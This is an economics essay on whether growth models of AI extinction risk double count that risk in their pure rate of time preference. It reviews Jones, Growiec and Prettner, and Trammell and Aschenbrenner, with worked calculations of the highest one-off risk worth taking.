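Suppose a modeller has borrowed a discount rate from climate economics and wants to add a lasting AI hazard. Parfit would have the modeller drop the borrowed rate and instead multiply the welfare at each date by humanity's estimated chance of surviving to that date, with AI among the causes of extinction. Tarsney might allow a discount rate for supernovae and gamma-ray bursts, but it would be too small to affect the answer.

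Chichilnisky and colleagues' approach leads to much the same calculation and gives no further reason to discount. A modeller who included both the AI hazard and the other hazard in the model but kept a borrowed discount rate of 1% would have to defend that rate on other grounds, such as impatience.

Mintz-Woo would keep a discount rate for outside events but recalculate it for the decision about AI. Removing the parts for leaving Earth and living under domes lowers his 0.12% to Stern's 0.1%. The modeller should also remove any AI risk from that figure, but Stern did not divide it by cause, so it would be easier to start from an estimate that excludes AI.

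If the borrowed rate reflects a dislike of catastrophes, subtracting the whole AI hazard removes too much. In the example above, adding a 2% AI hazard per generation to the existing 1% raises the discount rate by only one percentage point, from 50.5% to 51.5% (own arithmetic). Most of the rate would look like impatience, although the planner has none. Bommier and Zuber show that their criterion becomes an ordinary discounted sum when existing at all matters far more than being rich or poor, so the dislike of catastrophes may not be visible in the model's form. Outside that special case, the rate also rises with welfare, so AI that made people richer would increase the discount rate even if it were perfectly safe. Jones's planner adds up expected utilities, so ε is zero and subtracting an overlapping hazard in full is correct in his model.

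## When does an explicit AI risk count the same danger twice?

A model counts a source of extinction risk twice if the modeller allows for it in the pure rate of time preference and also adds it as an explicit risk. This can happen even when the two take different forms. For example, the pure rate might include a small yearly allowance for AI while the model also includes a one-off chance that AI kills everyone on the day it is adopted.

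### Dividing Stern's 0.1%

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026), a study of how much AI risk a planner should tolerate, reports March 2026 forecasts from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. Users put the chance of "human extinction (or almost extinction)" by 2100 at 5% on average, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. If Stern's 0.1% a year covered all causes in the same proportions, about 0.06% would come from AI and 0.04% from everything else.

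The split is illustrative, since Stern did not divide his figure among causes. The example also treats the 0.06% as a lasting AI hazard that humanity faces only if it adopts advanced AI.

### What the pure rate may stand for

The table adds the 0.06% to four pure rates that a modeller might borrow. The correct rate includes impatience and counts every danger once, in a world that adopts AI.

| What the pure rate stands for | Pure rate | After adding AI | Correct rate | Result |
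|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from causes other than AI | 0.04% | 0.10% | 0.10% | Correct |
| Extinction from all causes | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.10% | AI counts twice |
| Impatience alone | 1.00% | 1.06% | 1.10% | Other dangers are missing |
| Whatever fits observed behaviour | 2.70% | 2.76% | Unknown | Overlap is unknown |

Adding an AI hazard to a discount rate that covers only other dangers is correct because hazards add. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, the commentary on Jones's paper, suggests that his discount rate could be read as the yearly risk from sources other than AI. This reading is mathematically valid for any discount rate, but believable only for low ones. The commentary puts the rates used by the American and British governments at roughly 2% to 4%. Even a 2% yearly risk of extinction from causes other than AI would give humanity an 86% chance of dying out from them within a century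 (own arithmetic), so most of such a rate would have to represent something else.

If the pure rate already covers every cause of extinction, adding an explicit AI hazard of 0.06% counts the AI risk twice and raises the total from 0.10% to 0.16%. With one unit of welfare a year, the future is then worth 625 units instead of 1,000. The modeller should take the AI part out of the pure rate and keep the explicit hazard.

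A discount rate that reflects only impatience doesn't count any danger twice, but the model then leaves out the 0.04% risk from other dangers. Growiec and Prettner, who set such dangers aside, say that including a small constant risk from them would not change their results qualitatively as long as the discount rate is positive. The extra 0.04% matters more when the planner is more patient. It cuts the value of a future with constant welfare by a sixth at a discount rate of 0.2%, the lowest Growiec and Prettner use, but by less than 1% at 5%, their highest (own arithmetic).

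A rate of 2.70% would reconcile Stern's growth and curvature with a market return of 4%. The correct total would be 2.70% if savers had already allowed for all the dangers in the example, and 2.80% if they had allowed for none. People who saved in the 1970s may have worried about nuclear war, but few can have worried about AI, so a rate fitted to their behaviour probably overlaps very little with an explicit AI risk.

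### A test for overlap

One way to test a model for double counting is to suppose somebody proved that AI could never kill everyone. The model's explicit AI risk would fall to zero, and if the proof also justified lowering the pure rate, the model had counted some of the danger twice. For example, if 0.06 percentage points of Stern's 0.1% stood for AI, the proof would be a reason to lower the rate to 0.04%. A planner whose 1% rate reflected only impatience would have no reason to change it. The test is inconclusive for a rate fitted to behaviour. Savers who had feared AI would now save more, so the fitted rate would fall, but nobody can tell by how much from the old rate alone.

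The test depends on the modeller's reasons for choosing the rate. It can't yet be applied to a modeller who would keep 2% only because other papers use it, since that doesn't justify the rate.

If the test reveals an overlap, the modeller should subtract only the AI allowance that was in the pure rate, which may be much smaller than the explicit risk. Some people close to the technology think the danger is far larger than Stern's figure allows for. According to the Greek news site Insider.gr, which summarised a Bloomberg article in September 2026, the head of a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. That is at least 1% a year (own arithmetic). Subtracting 1% from Stern's 0.1% would leave a rate of −0.9%, which makes no sense as an allowance for the remaining dangers. The modeller should therefore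 subtract only the 0.06% allowance, even when entering an explicit AI risk of 1%.

The two numbers may also differ because forecasts usually allow for the possibility that nobody builds advanced AI. Growiec and Prettner break the risk into four steps: advanced AI arrives, it takes over key decisions, its goals conflict with human welfare from the start, or they come to conflict with it later and nobody can correct them. With even odds at each step, the chance of disaster is

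(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.19

Once advanced AI has arrived, the first 0.5 drops out of both terms and the chance doubles from about 19% to 37.5%. An allowance for AI inside a discount rate would reflect the 19%, while a model of what happens after arrival should use the 37.5%.

### The world without AI

A pure rate applies to every option a planner compares, including never adopting AI, while an explicit AI risk applies only if the planner adopts AI. If the pure rate includes an allowance for AI risk, the model therefore discounts the world without AI for a danger that doesn't exist there.

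The table shows the effect on a perfectly patient planner who receives one unit of welfare a year until extinction (own arithmetic).

| | Never adopt AI | Adopt AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rate | 0.04% | 0.10% |
| Correct value of the future | 2,500 | 1,000 |
| Rate with the double count | 0.10% | 0.16% |
| Value with the double count | 1,000 | 625 |

The double count adds 0.06 to both discount rates, which removes 60% of the value of the future without AI but only 37.5% of the value of the future with it. The future without AI loses more because it is safer, so more of its value lies in distant years. At the correct rates, AI would have to multiply welfare by 2.5 to be worth adopting, but with the double count a factor of 1.6 would be enough. Counting the danger of AI twice therefore makes the planner more willing to adopt it, contrary to what one would expect.

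The comparison assumes that refusing AI removes its danger, which may be true for humanity as a whole but not for a single country whose rivals carry on. If refusal removed only half of the AI hazard, the other 0.03% would belong in the rate for both options. The correct rates would then be 0.07% without adoption and 0.10% with it, and AI would have to multiply welfare by only about 1.4 to be worth adopting (own arithmetic).

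### How reliable the shares are

Other forecasts divide the risk differently. In *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, Tamay (2021) collected Metaculus forecasts for each cause of near extinction by 2100 and updated them in September 2023. The forecasts were 3.39% for AI, 0.07% for pathogens, 0.06% for nuclear war, 0.01% for nanotechnology, 0.13% for other risks and almost nothing for climate change. Growiec and Prettner also cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who in 2020 put the total risk at one in six and the AI part at about one in ten. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, estimated a 1% chance of extinction by 2100, with 0.38% from AI.

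| Forecast | All causes | AI | AI part of a 0.1% rate (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, March 2026 | 5% | 3% | 0.06% |
| Metaculus, September 2023 | 3.66% (sum of causes) | 3.39% | 0.09% |
| Ord, 2020 | 16.7% | 10% | 0.06% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 1% | 0.38% | 0.04% |

The totals differ by a factor of almost seventeen, but the AI part of a 0.1% rate stays between 0.04% and 0.09%. The shares may also be more trustworthy than the totals. Growiec and Prettner repeat a warning that Metaculus forecasts are probably too optimistic, because a forecaster's points won't matter if everyone is dead. A commenter on Tamay's post replied that few forecasters will be alive to collect points in 2100 anyway, so even a slight concern for accuracy should outweigh the incentive to underestimate the risk. If forecasters do underestimate it, by the same proportion for every cause, the totals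 will be too low but the shares will be right.

Forecasts of "near extinction" also include outcomes that people survive. Tamay explains that the Metaculus questions define the term as the loss of at least 95% of the population within 25 years, which could leave about 400 million people alive. On the site's direct question, *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017), about 1,800 forecasters gave a 1% chance in October 2025. On a related question, forecasters gave a 22% chance that extinction would follow within 20 years of the population falling below 400 million, though only 44 people had answered. Multiplying that by the 5% for near extinction gives 1.1% (own arithmetic), close to the direct forecast.

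This partly answers the complaint in *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* that the site's forecasts seem to contradict each other. The post compares a 0.3% chance of extinction with the chance of a different event, a fall in population of more than 95%, which is 3.66% or 12.16% depending on how the site combines its users' answers. Other discrepancies are harder to explain. On a question by the user lbiii (2024), forecasters gave a 2% chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100, twice the site's figure for extinction from any cause.

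AI's share of the risk seems to be larger for more severe catastrophes. In June 2026, Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* gave AI a 25% chance of being the cause if a global catastrophe (the loss of at least a tenth of the population within five years) occurred, well below its 60% share of near extinction. In September 2025, the page for Metaculus' *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018) showed a 35% chance of such a loss, and a 25% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of people. Multiplying the 35% by both 25% figures gives AI a 2.2% chance of causing near extinction (own arithmetic), reasonably close to the 3 points in the running example.

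A constant 0.06% probably misstates the timing of the risk. Seventy-one Metaculus users forecast when the last human would die if AI caused extinction before 2300, and their central date was 2046. If they are right, most of the AI hazard falls in the next few decades, whereas Stern's rate never changes.

### Extinction, disempowerment and cancelled projects

Many estimates of AI risk cover more than extinction. Growiec and Prettner's p(doom), the probability of an AI disaster, includes permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future. Ord's figure covers existential catastrophe, which also includes survival in an irreversibly worse state. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reproduces a December 2024 survey of researchers in which the middle estimate for "extinction or extreme disempowerment" was 10%, a figure that doesn't separate the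 two outcomes.

Disempowered people still exist, so an explicit risk of disempowerment does not overlap with Stern's allowance for extinction, and a modeller who subtracted it would remove too much. Nor does it act like a full hazard. Suppose the 0.06% were a yearly chance of a permanent halving of welfare, with the other hazard still at 0.04%. The planner could expect 1,000 years at full welfare before one of the two events occurred. There would be a 60% chance that disempowerment came first, followed by an expected 2,500 years at half welfare. The future would be worth

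1,000 + (0.6 × 2,500 × 0.5) = 1,750

compared with 1,000 if the 0.06% were a chance of extinction (own arithmetic). If life under disempowerment were bad enough to count as negative welfare, the future would be worth less than 1,000, and treating the risk as extinction would understate the harm.

The Green Book's 1% allowance for catastrophe covers an even wider range of events. Even if a tenth of it represented extinction risk, the AI part would be only 0.06 percentage points at the shares in the example, and subtracting an explicit AI hazard of 1% would wrongly remove the entire allowance. The allowance also partly covers projects that new technology makes obsolete. In a model of the whole economy, such obsolescence is part of the growth that AI brings, so a modeller who borrowed the 1% would discount the future because of a technology whose benefits are already counted elsewhere in the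 model.

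## What do the published AI models put into their discount rates?

None of the best-known models of AI growth and catastrophe openly counts the same extinction risk twice. For most of them, though, double counting can't be ruled out, because the economists who built them don't explain what their discount rates represent. Growiec and Prettner come closest to double counting, because they include an explicit probability that humanity survives and also list fear of human extinction among the possible reasons for their discount rate.

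### Jones on whether to adopt AI

Jones builds two models in his 2023 working paper. In the simple one, a planner decides how many years, T, to run an AI that makes consumption grow at rate g and carries a yearly extinction risk, a. Jones applies all the growth and all the risk at once, so a constant population of N people has expected welfare of

exp(−aT) × (1/ρ) × N × u(c₀ × exp(gT))

Here c₀ is consumption per person today. The factor 1/ρ multiplies welfare by the same amount whatever T is, so it does not affect the best choice of T. Jones finds that the planner should run the AI until a year of life is worth g/a years of consumption, and ρ does not appear in that rule. Including an allowance for AI risk in ρ would therefore not change the planner's decision.

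The discount rate does affect the decision in Jones's richer model, where growth takes time. Welfare there is the discounted sum of the utility of everyone alive at each date:

U = ∫ exp(−ρt) × N(t) × u(c(t)) dt

The population N(t) grows at the birth rate b minus the death rate m. AI carries a one-off extinction risk p, and the planner adopts AI if (1 − p) times welfare with AI exceeds welfare without it. Jones sets ρ − b to 1% and m to 1%, which makes the effective discount rate 2%. He calls ρ − b an "effective rate of time preference" and gives no source for its value. The death rate m represents individual mortality, and 1% implies a life expectancy of 100 years.

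The first 1% is what remains after Jones subtracts the birth rate from the pure rate of time preference, so if births balance deaths, the pure rate is 2% (own arithmetic). Any allowance for extinction would have to be part of that 2%, but Jones doesn't mention one. If somebody proved AI safe, p would fall to zero, and nothing in Jones's assumptions would then justify a lower ρ. There is no sign of a double count, although one is still possible because the rate is unexplained. Jones may have left out extinction risks other than AI.

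Such an omission matters little at an effective rate of 2%, but Jones also lowers ρ − b to −0.45% to see what happens when the planner cares more about the distant future. The effective rate is then 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with an AI that halves mortality. He chose −0.45% to keep the total value of the future finite, not to estimate anyone's impatience. If that figure included even the 0.06% AI allowance from the earlier example, removing the allowance would make the effective rate with AI negative and the value of the future infinite. If it left out a 0.04% hazard from other causes, adding that hazard would reduce the value of a future with constant welfare by 44% (own arithmetic).

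### Separate rates for individuals and society

Jones later separated the discount rate people apply to their own lives from the rate a government applies to future generations. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, the commentary on his paper, describes a draft in which each person has a lifetime utility of

∫ exp(−(i + m)x) × u(c) dx

where x is the person's age, i is the rate at which people discount their own future, and m is mortality. The planner then adds up these lifetime utilities for everyone born at each date t, weighted by exp(−st), where s is the social discount rate. The commentary suggests that i could come from people's behaviour in markets, while s is a judgement about how much future generations should count. Someone who gives them nearly equal weight would set s close to zero. Neither rate is described there as an allowance for extinction.

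The 2024 journal article, *The AI Dilemma*, seems to have kept the distinction. It carries the economics subject code for social discount rates, which the working paper lacked. In slides summarising the article, Jones (2025) says that one of its main findings holds "even if the social discount rate falls to zero". A rate of zero includes no allowance for extinction, so that finding cannot depend on a double count.

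In this model, a planner would accept a large risk of extinction in return for an AI that halves mortality. If welfare is the same every year, a life is worth 1/(i + m) times one year's welfare, where i is the individual discount rate and m is the mortality rate. That is 50 when both rates are 1%, and halving mortality raises it to about 67. The social discount rate, s, multiplies the value of each generation's lives by the same factor with or without AI, so it cancels out when the planner compares the two. An allowance for extinction risk would also cancel out if it were included in s, but not if it were included in i.

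Having two rates makes it harder to decide where the danger from causes other than AI belongs. Suppose humanity faces a 0.1% yearly extinction hazard from asteroids and nuclear war. A person born in 2100 will reach age 40 only if humanity survives until 2100 and then for another 40 years. The hazard must therefore enter both the social rate, for the years before the birth, and the individual rate, for the years after it. The two rates cover different years, so this is not a double count.

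For example, suppose there is one birth a year, each year of life is worth one unit of welfare, and s, i and m are each 1%. With no extinction hazard, the future is worth 5,000 units. Adding the 0.1% hazard to both rates gives the correct value of 4,329. Adding it only to the social rate gives 4,545, because this leaves out the chance that extinction cuts short a life that has already begun (own arithmetic).

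### Reading the rate as other dangers

The commentary on Jones also offers its own extension of his simple model. The earlier suggestion that ρ might stand for extinction from causes other than AI makes no difference to the decision in Jones's version, because ρ cancels. In the extension, the risk builds up year by year while the AI is running, and the economy grows by 2% a year when it isn't. The discount rate now matters. In this reference's notation, expected welfare is

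∫₀ᵀ exp(−(ρ + a)t) × u(c) dt + exp(−aT) × ∫_T^∞ exp(−ρt) × u(c) dt

While the AI runs, the planner discounts at ρ + a. After the planner switches it off, the rate returns to ρ because the AI is no longer a threat, though other dangers such as asteroids remain. Everything after that point is also multiplied by exp(−aT), the probability that humanity survived the AI. If ρ covers only the other dangers, this formula counts every danger once.

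If ρ includes an allowance for AI risk, that allowance still applies after the AI is shut down. Suppose AI and other dangers each carry a 1% yearly hazard, and a perfectly patient planner runs the AI for ten years. If welfare is one unit a year, the future is worth about 91 units. If ρ is 2% because it already includes AI, the same formula gives about 46 units (own arithmetic). Most of the loss arises because the formula wrongly applies the AI hazard to every year after the shutdown.

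The commentary therefore avoids the double count in principle, but the government rates of 2% to 4% that it takes as typical don't fit this interpretation, because they are rates on money and so allow for economic growth as well as danger. The commentary also mentions rates below 1% for people who care strongly about the distant future. Those would be easier to defend as an allowance for other dangers, although 0.9% would still be nine times Stern's figure.

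### Jones on spending to make AI safer

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that society will develop AI and looks at how much it should pay to reduce the danger. His decision-maker is a selfish person who divides income between consumption, c, and safety spending, x, to maximise

u(c) + (1 − p(x)) × β × V

V is the value of the rest of the person's life, and p(x) is a one-off extinction risk that falls as safety spending rises. In the main calibration, the risk is 1% without any such spending and arrives after ten years. Future generations get no weight, although Jones shows how to add them. The discount factor β is 0.99 a year, or about 0.904 over ten years.

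Jones doesn't explain the 0.99, but he is clearer than the other modellers about where each risk belongs. He writes that other existential risks "could readily be included via the discount factor β", and his slides give nuclear war and an asteroid impact as examples. He keeps AI risk separate, in p(x). The word "could" implies that the 0.99 does not yet include the other dangers. On this evidence, the model does not double count extinction risk. Adding a hazard of 0.04% a year to β for the other dangers, as he suggests, would lower the ten-year discount factor by only 0.4% (own arithmetic).

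An allowance for AI risk hidden in the discount rate would have little effect in Jones's model in any case. Most models of this kind value the future by discounting many years of welfare, so a small error in the rate builds up over time. Jones instead takes V from the $10 million that American policymakers typically assign to a life, which is about 180 times average yearly consumption. He reduces this by a quarter, because a 40-year-old with 40 years to live will have only 30 left when the risk arrives. He then applies the explicit discount factor to just the ten years of waiting, which brings the value of the remaining life to about 120 years of consumption. If 0.06 percentage points of the 1% discount rate stood for AI risk, removing them would raise that figure by only 0.6% (own arithmetic).

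The $10 million figure implicitly includes the discounting of later years. Such values are based on what people will give up to avoid small risks of death, so they reflect people's impatience and perhaps some of their beliefs about AI. That makes V hard to break down, but few of the choices behind the figure can have had much to do with AI.

### Growiec and Prettner's two allowances

Growiec and Prettner keep the AI risk visibly separate from the discount rate. In the April 2026 version of *The Economics of p(doom)*, welfare after AI takes over the main economic and political decisions is

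W = ∫ exp(−ρt) × M(t) × u(C(t)) dt

C is consumption and M(t) is the probability that humanity survives until date t. A one-off risk lowers M to 1 − p at the start and leaves it there. If everyone knew the date of extinction, M would stay at one until that date and then drop to zero. If the danger rises with consumption, M falls faster as the economy grows. The formula is more general than Jones's, and because M already includes the extinction risk from AI, there is no obvious reason to include it again in ρ.

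Growiec and Prettner use discount rates (ρ) of 0.2%, 1%, 3% and 5%, with 3% as their main case. They consider this range realistic and historically justified but don't break any of the rates into components. They also use ρ to allow for population growth. If a planner adds up everyone's welfare and the population grows by 1% a year, a ρ of 3% corresponds to a 4% rate before that growth is subtracted.

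Growiec and Prettner write in a footnote that ρ may reflect shortsightedness, limited rationality, a concern for fairness between generations, or "the fear of individual death or human extinction". If that fear includes extinction caused by AI, the model counts the risk twice, in ρ and in M(t). A proof that AI was safe would then raise M(t) to one and also justify a lower ρ, so the model would fail the test for overlap.

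Growiec and Prettner's other work allows a more favourable interpretation. In *The Paradox of Doom*, they call the risk of extinction "an indispensable component of the discount rate", but that component need not be in ρ. In the p(doom) paper, they call the whole product exp(−ρt) × M(t) the "extinction-adjusted discount factor". If M(t) provides the indispensable component, ρ can be free of extinction risk and the model counts that risk only once. However, the footnote is about ρ alone, and it is unclear from the footnote whether the fear comes from AI, from other dangers, or from a dislike of extinction beyond its probability. We therefore can't tell whether the model double counts extinction risk.

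Growiec and Prettner have a partial defence because they try many values of ρ, so a reader who thinks that 3% includes too much can look at the results for 1%. This works well in the middle of the range. With ρ = 3%, 30% growth and γ = 1.5, their planner would accept an AI certain to cause extinction only if extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover. If the 3% contained an AI allowance of 0.06 percentage points, removing it would lengthen this to about 200 years (own arithmetic).

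The defence is weaker for patient planners. At a rate of 0.2%, the minimum is 3,567 years. Removing the same 0.06 percentage points lowers the rate to 0.14%, which is outside the range Growiec and Prettner tried, and raises the minimum to about 5,300 years (own arithmetic). If the fear of extinction accounted for a full percentage point, removing it would reduce a 1% rate to zero. Surviving for ever would then have infinite value, and no extinction date would be late enough.

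Growiec and Prettner would add the hazard from other dangers, h, to ρ, provided AI doesn't change h. The model would then no longer omit those dangers, but it could still count some of them twice. If ρ already includes the perceived risk of nuclear war, ρ + h counts that risk twice, even if the model treats AI correctly.

The condition that AI leaves the hazard h unchanged is also doubtful, as Growiec and Prettner acknowledge. AI could lower h by designing vaccines, enforcing nuclear disarmament or helping people settle other planets, or raise it by designing pathogens or making nuclear escalation more likely. Either way, h would differ between the worlds with and without AI, so a single discount rate could not represent both. Growiec and Prettner expect the direct danger from AI to be far greater than any such change in h.

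Finally, Growiec and Prettner argue that it may be right to deliberately include fear of extinction in the discount rate, ρ. Evolution may have made people more averse to a risk of everyone dying than to an equal risk of dying individually, because a population can replace individuals who die but can't recover from extinction. If society gives extinction more weight than its true probability justifies, they would add the excess to ρ. M(t) contains only the true probability, so adding the excess would not count the same risk twice.

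This works if the excess is the same every year and in every scenario. A planner who overestimates the yearly hazard by 0.5 percentage points, with or without AI, behaves as if ρ were 0.5 points higher. But if the planner overestimates only the hazard from AI, the excess exists only in the world with AI, while ρ applies to both worlds. A separate adjustment to M(t) in the world with AI would represent this planner better.

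Raising the discount rate to represent a greater dislike of extinction can also make the planner accept extinction sooner. An increase in ρ from 3% to 5% shortens the minimum time the planner would accept before certain extinction from 196 years to 118, because the planner cares less about what would have happened after that date. This is a good reason to keep an aversion to extinction out of ρ, even when including it wouldn't double count the probability of extinction.

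Growiec and Prettner's results also differ from Jones's because they value life much more. They set utility to zero at a minimum level of consumption, and their published results are consistent with a starting level about 47,000 times higher. If average consumption were $47,000 a year, the minimum would be one dollar. With γ = 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's calibration. At their main settings, the planner accepts a one-off extinction risk of up to 0.28%. With Jones's value of life and everything else unchanged, the limit would be about 16% (own arithmetic). This difference has much more to do with the value of life than with the discount rate, though an economist comparing the two papers could easily attribute it to the discount rate.

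### Models of all man-made dangers

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object that models of this kind often treat a world without new technology as perfectly safe. They argue that if dangerous technology already exists, further progress can reduce the danger by producing technical solutions sooner and by making society rich enough to pay for safety. They therefore find that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero.

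Their explicit hazard covers more than AI. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner count nuclear weapons, biotechnology and climate change among the technologies that have raised the risk. They define an existential catastrophe as one that kills everyone or permanently reduces global welfare to about zero. As Growiec and Prettner describe the model, the yearly hazard is

hazard = constant × C^ε × x^β

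where C is consumption and x is the share of output that society consumes instead of spending on safety. The exponents ε and β determine how quickly the hazard rises with each of them, and this β has nothing to do with Jones's discount factor. If ε is 1, doubling consumption doubles the hazard unless society spends more on safety. Humanity can survive indefinitely only if x falls towards zero fast enough.

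Trammell and Aschenbrenner's hazard covers all man-made dangers, so a discount rate based on extinction risk would double count more of that risk here than in a model of AI alone. If Stern's 0.1% consisted of 0.06% for AI and 0.04% for everything else, the hazard would cover the 0.06% and most of the 0.04%, leaving only natural dangers. Growiec and Prettner estimate that humanity could expect to survive those for at least a few hundred thousand years, which implies a yearly hazard of less than 0.001% (own arithmetic). A modeller who used Stern's rate would have to remove almost all of it to avoid double counting.

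Some of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's (2024) argument doesn't depend on the discount rate. In the December 2024 version, they explain that faster progress reduces the time society spends at each level of technology. If one level carries a yearly hazard of 0.1%, staying there for a century means a 9.5% chance of catastrophe, while passing through in fifty years means 4.9% (own arithmetic). These probabilities are the same however impatient people are. The discount rate matters when a planner decides how much consumption to give up for safety. A planner who counted the hazard twice would undervalue the future and give up too little.

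The meaning of their rate is less certain. The model grew out of the question of what happens to existential risk when people are impatient and care little about the distant future, which suggests a rate based on impatience. But 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a blog post about the paper, quotes a remark that "it is uncontroversial to discount later periods for reasons of uncertainty". Discounting for uncertainty about whether humanity will still exist would double count the risk already in the explicit hazard, while discounting for uncertainty about how technology or policy will develop would not. The quotation alone doesn't show which uncertainty is meant, so whether this model double counts is also undetermined.

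According to Jones, a 2024 article by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman on regulating transformative technologies shows that it can be best to delay adopting a technology with large benefits and large costs if the costs are irreversible. Extinction is the most extreme irreversible cost, but other irreversible costs leave everyone alive. A discount rate that allowed for extinction would double count the cost in such a model only to the extent that the cost was extinction. The chance of permanent economic damage, for instance, would be a separate risk that the modeller should count in full.

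### The models compared

The verdicts below cover only whether a model double counts extinction risk. A model that doesn't may still use a discount rate that is too high or leave out other dangers.

| Model | How the danger enters | Discount rate and its stated meaning | Double count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, simple model (2023) | Yearly AI risk, applied all at once | ρ, which cancels out | None that affects the decision |
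| Jones, richer model (2023) | One-off AI risk | 1% time preference after subtracting births, with no source, plus 1% individual mortality | None found |
| Jones's later version, as described in *‘The AI Dilemma’* | One-off AI risk | Separate rates for a person's own future and for future generations | None found |
| Extension in *‘The AI Dilemma’* | Yearly AI risk while AI is running | 2% to 4%, or below 1%; may stand for dangers other than AI | None if ρ excludes AI |
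| Jones, safety spending (2025) | One-off AI risk after about ten years | 1%, unexplained; other dangers could be added | None found |
| Growiec and Prettner (2026) | Explicit probability of survival | 0.2% to 5%; may include fear of extinction | Undetermined |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) | Yearly hazard from all man-made dangers | Impatience, possibly also uncertainty | Undetermined |
| Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) | Irreversible cost, which need not be extinction | Overlap possible only if the cost is extinction | Undetermined |

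## How does removing the double count change the one-off AI risk worth taking?

If utility has a ceiling and AI affects only growth, removing the double count usually lowers the highest one-off AI risk worth taking. This cutoff can fall by more than half for a very patient planner, but it barely changes for one who discounts at 2% a year. If AI also makes other causes of extinction less likely, removing the double count can raise the cutoff a lot.

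### When the discount rate cancels

In Jones's simple model, where all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, a double count makes no difference. The planner keeps the AI running until the loss from one more year equals the gain:

a × (N/ρ) × v(c) = g × (N/ρ)

The left side is the yearly risk of extinction, a, times the value of the lives at stake, and the right side is the value of the extra growth, g. The population N and the discounting factor 1/ρ cancel from both sides, leaving the earlier rule, v(c) = g/a, where v(c) is the value of a year of life. Markus' Academy, a lecture series at Princeton, makes the same point in its summary of Jones's May 2023 talk.

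Suppose AI brings 10% growth and a 1% extinction risk each year. The planner should run it until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, compared with six today. With logarithmic utility, the value of life rises so slowly that consumption must first grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years and means a one in three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, the planner stops after 4.5 years, when consumption is 57% higher and the accumulated risk is 4%. With γ = 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, at an accumulated risk of 2%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the threshold, g/a, falls to five years of consumption. A year of life is already worth six, so the planner never turns the AI on.

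The result is much more sensitive to the explicit risk than to the discount rate, so it matters which one a modeller reduces to remove an overlap. Taking the 0.06 percentage points from the explicit 1% instead of from ρ would introduce an error into a model that had none. With logarithmic utility, the planner would then run the AI for about 46 years and accept a 35% chance of extinction (own arithmetic).

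### The cutoff when growth takes time

In Jones's richer model, the planner adopts AI if (1 − p) × U(AI) is greater than U(no AI), so the highest acceptable risk is

p* = 1 − U(no AI) / U(AI)

To calculate the two values of U, set today's consumption to one and choose the utility function so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption today. With logarithmic utility, this gives u = 6 + ln(c). Consumption grows at rate g, so utility after t years is 6 + gt, and its discounted total is

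U = 6/R + g/R²

With 10% growth under AI and 2% without it, the cutoff simplifies to

p* = 0.08 / (6R + 0.10)

With γ = 2, the utility function is u = 7 − 1/c. It starts at 6 and can never exceed 7, however rich people become. Its discounted total is

U = 7/R − 1/(R + g)

At Jones's effective discount rate of 2%, the formula for γ = 2 gives 325 units without AI and 341.7 with it, so p* is 4.9%, the same as in his table. The logarithmic formula gives 36.4%. Jones reports 35.0% for a curvature of 1.01, which he uses as a stand-in for logarithmic utility. The formula for γ = 3 gives 1.9%, as does his table.

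Jones also considers a "singularity", in which AI immediately makes consumption infinite. The cutoff then rises to only 7.1% for γ = 2 and 2.6% for γ = 3. With γ = 2, infinite wealth raises utility from 6 to 7, so even a planner who cared only about the present moment would accept at most a one in seven chance of extinction. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, slides for a talk at the International Monetary Fund, Jones (2025) explains the diminishing returns to consumption by remarking that nobody needs "a 4th flat screen TV".

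### Removing 0.06 percentage points

In the earlier example, a rate of 0.10% like Stern's consists of 0.06% for AI and 0.04% for other dangers. The model already includes the one-off AI risk, so the correct effective rate is 0.04%. The table compares this correction with removing the same 0.06 percentage points from a rate of 2% (own arithmetic, assuming 10% growth with AI and 2% without).

| Curvature (γ) | p* at 0.10% | p* at 0.04% | p* at 2.00% | p* at 1.94% |
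|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 75.5% | 78.1% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1.01 | 59.5% | 49.2% | 35.0% | 35.6% |
| 2 | 0.54% | 0.22% | 4.88% | 4.82% |
| 3 | 0.15% | 0.06% | 1.88% | 1.84% |

With γ = 2, a planner who uses Stern's rate and counts AI risk twice accepts more than twice the one-off risk they should. If the true one-off risk were 0.4%, this planner would adopt AI, but a planner with the correct rate would refuse it. With a 2% discount rate, the mistake changes the decision only if the risk is between 4.82% and 4.88%, and nobody can estimate it that precisely.

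Uncertainty about the curvature of the utility function affects the cutoff much more than the double count of 0.06 percentage points does. At a discount rate of 0.04%, the cutoff is 78.1% with logarithmic utility and 0.22% with γ = 2.

### Why the direction depends on curvature

With γ = 2, faster growth mostly makes people rich sooner. The gap in utility between the worlds with and without AI peaks at 0.53 units after about 20 years and falls to 0.14 after a century. It shrinks because ordinary growth of 2% makes everyone more than seven times richer over that century, which brings utility close to its ceiling in both worlds. Without discounting, the gap over all time adds up to 40 units, equivalent to 5.7 years of life at the ceiling (own arithmetic).

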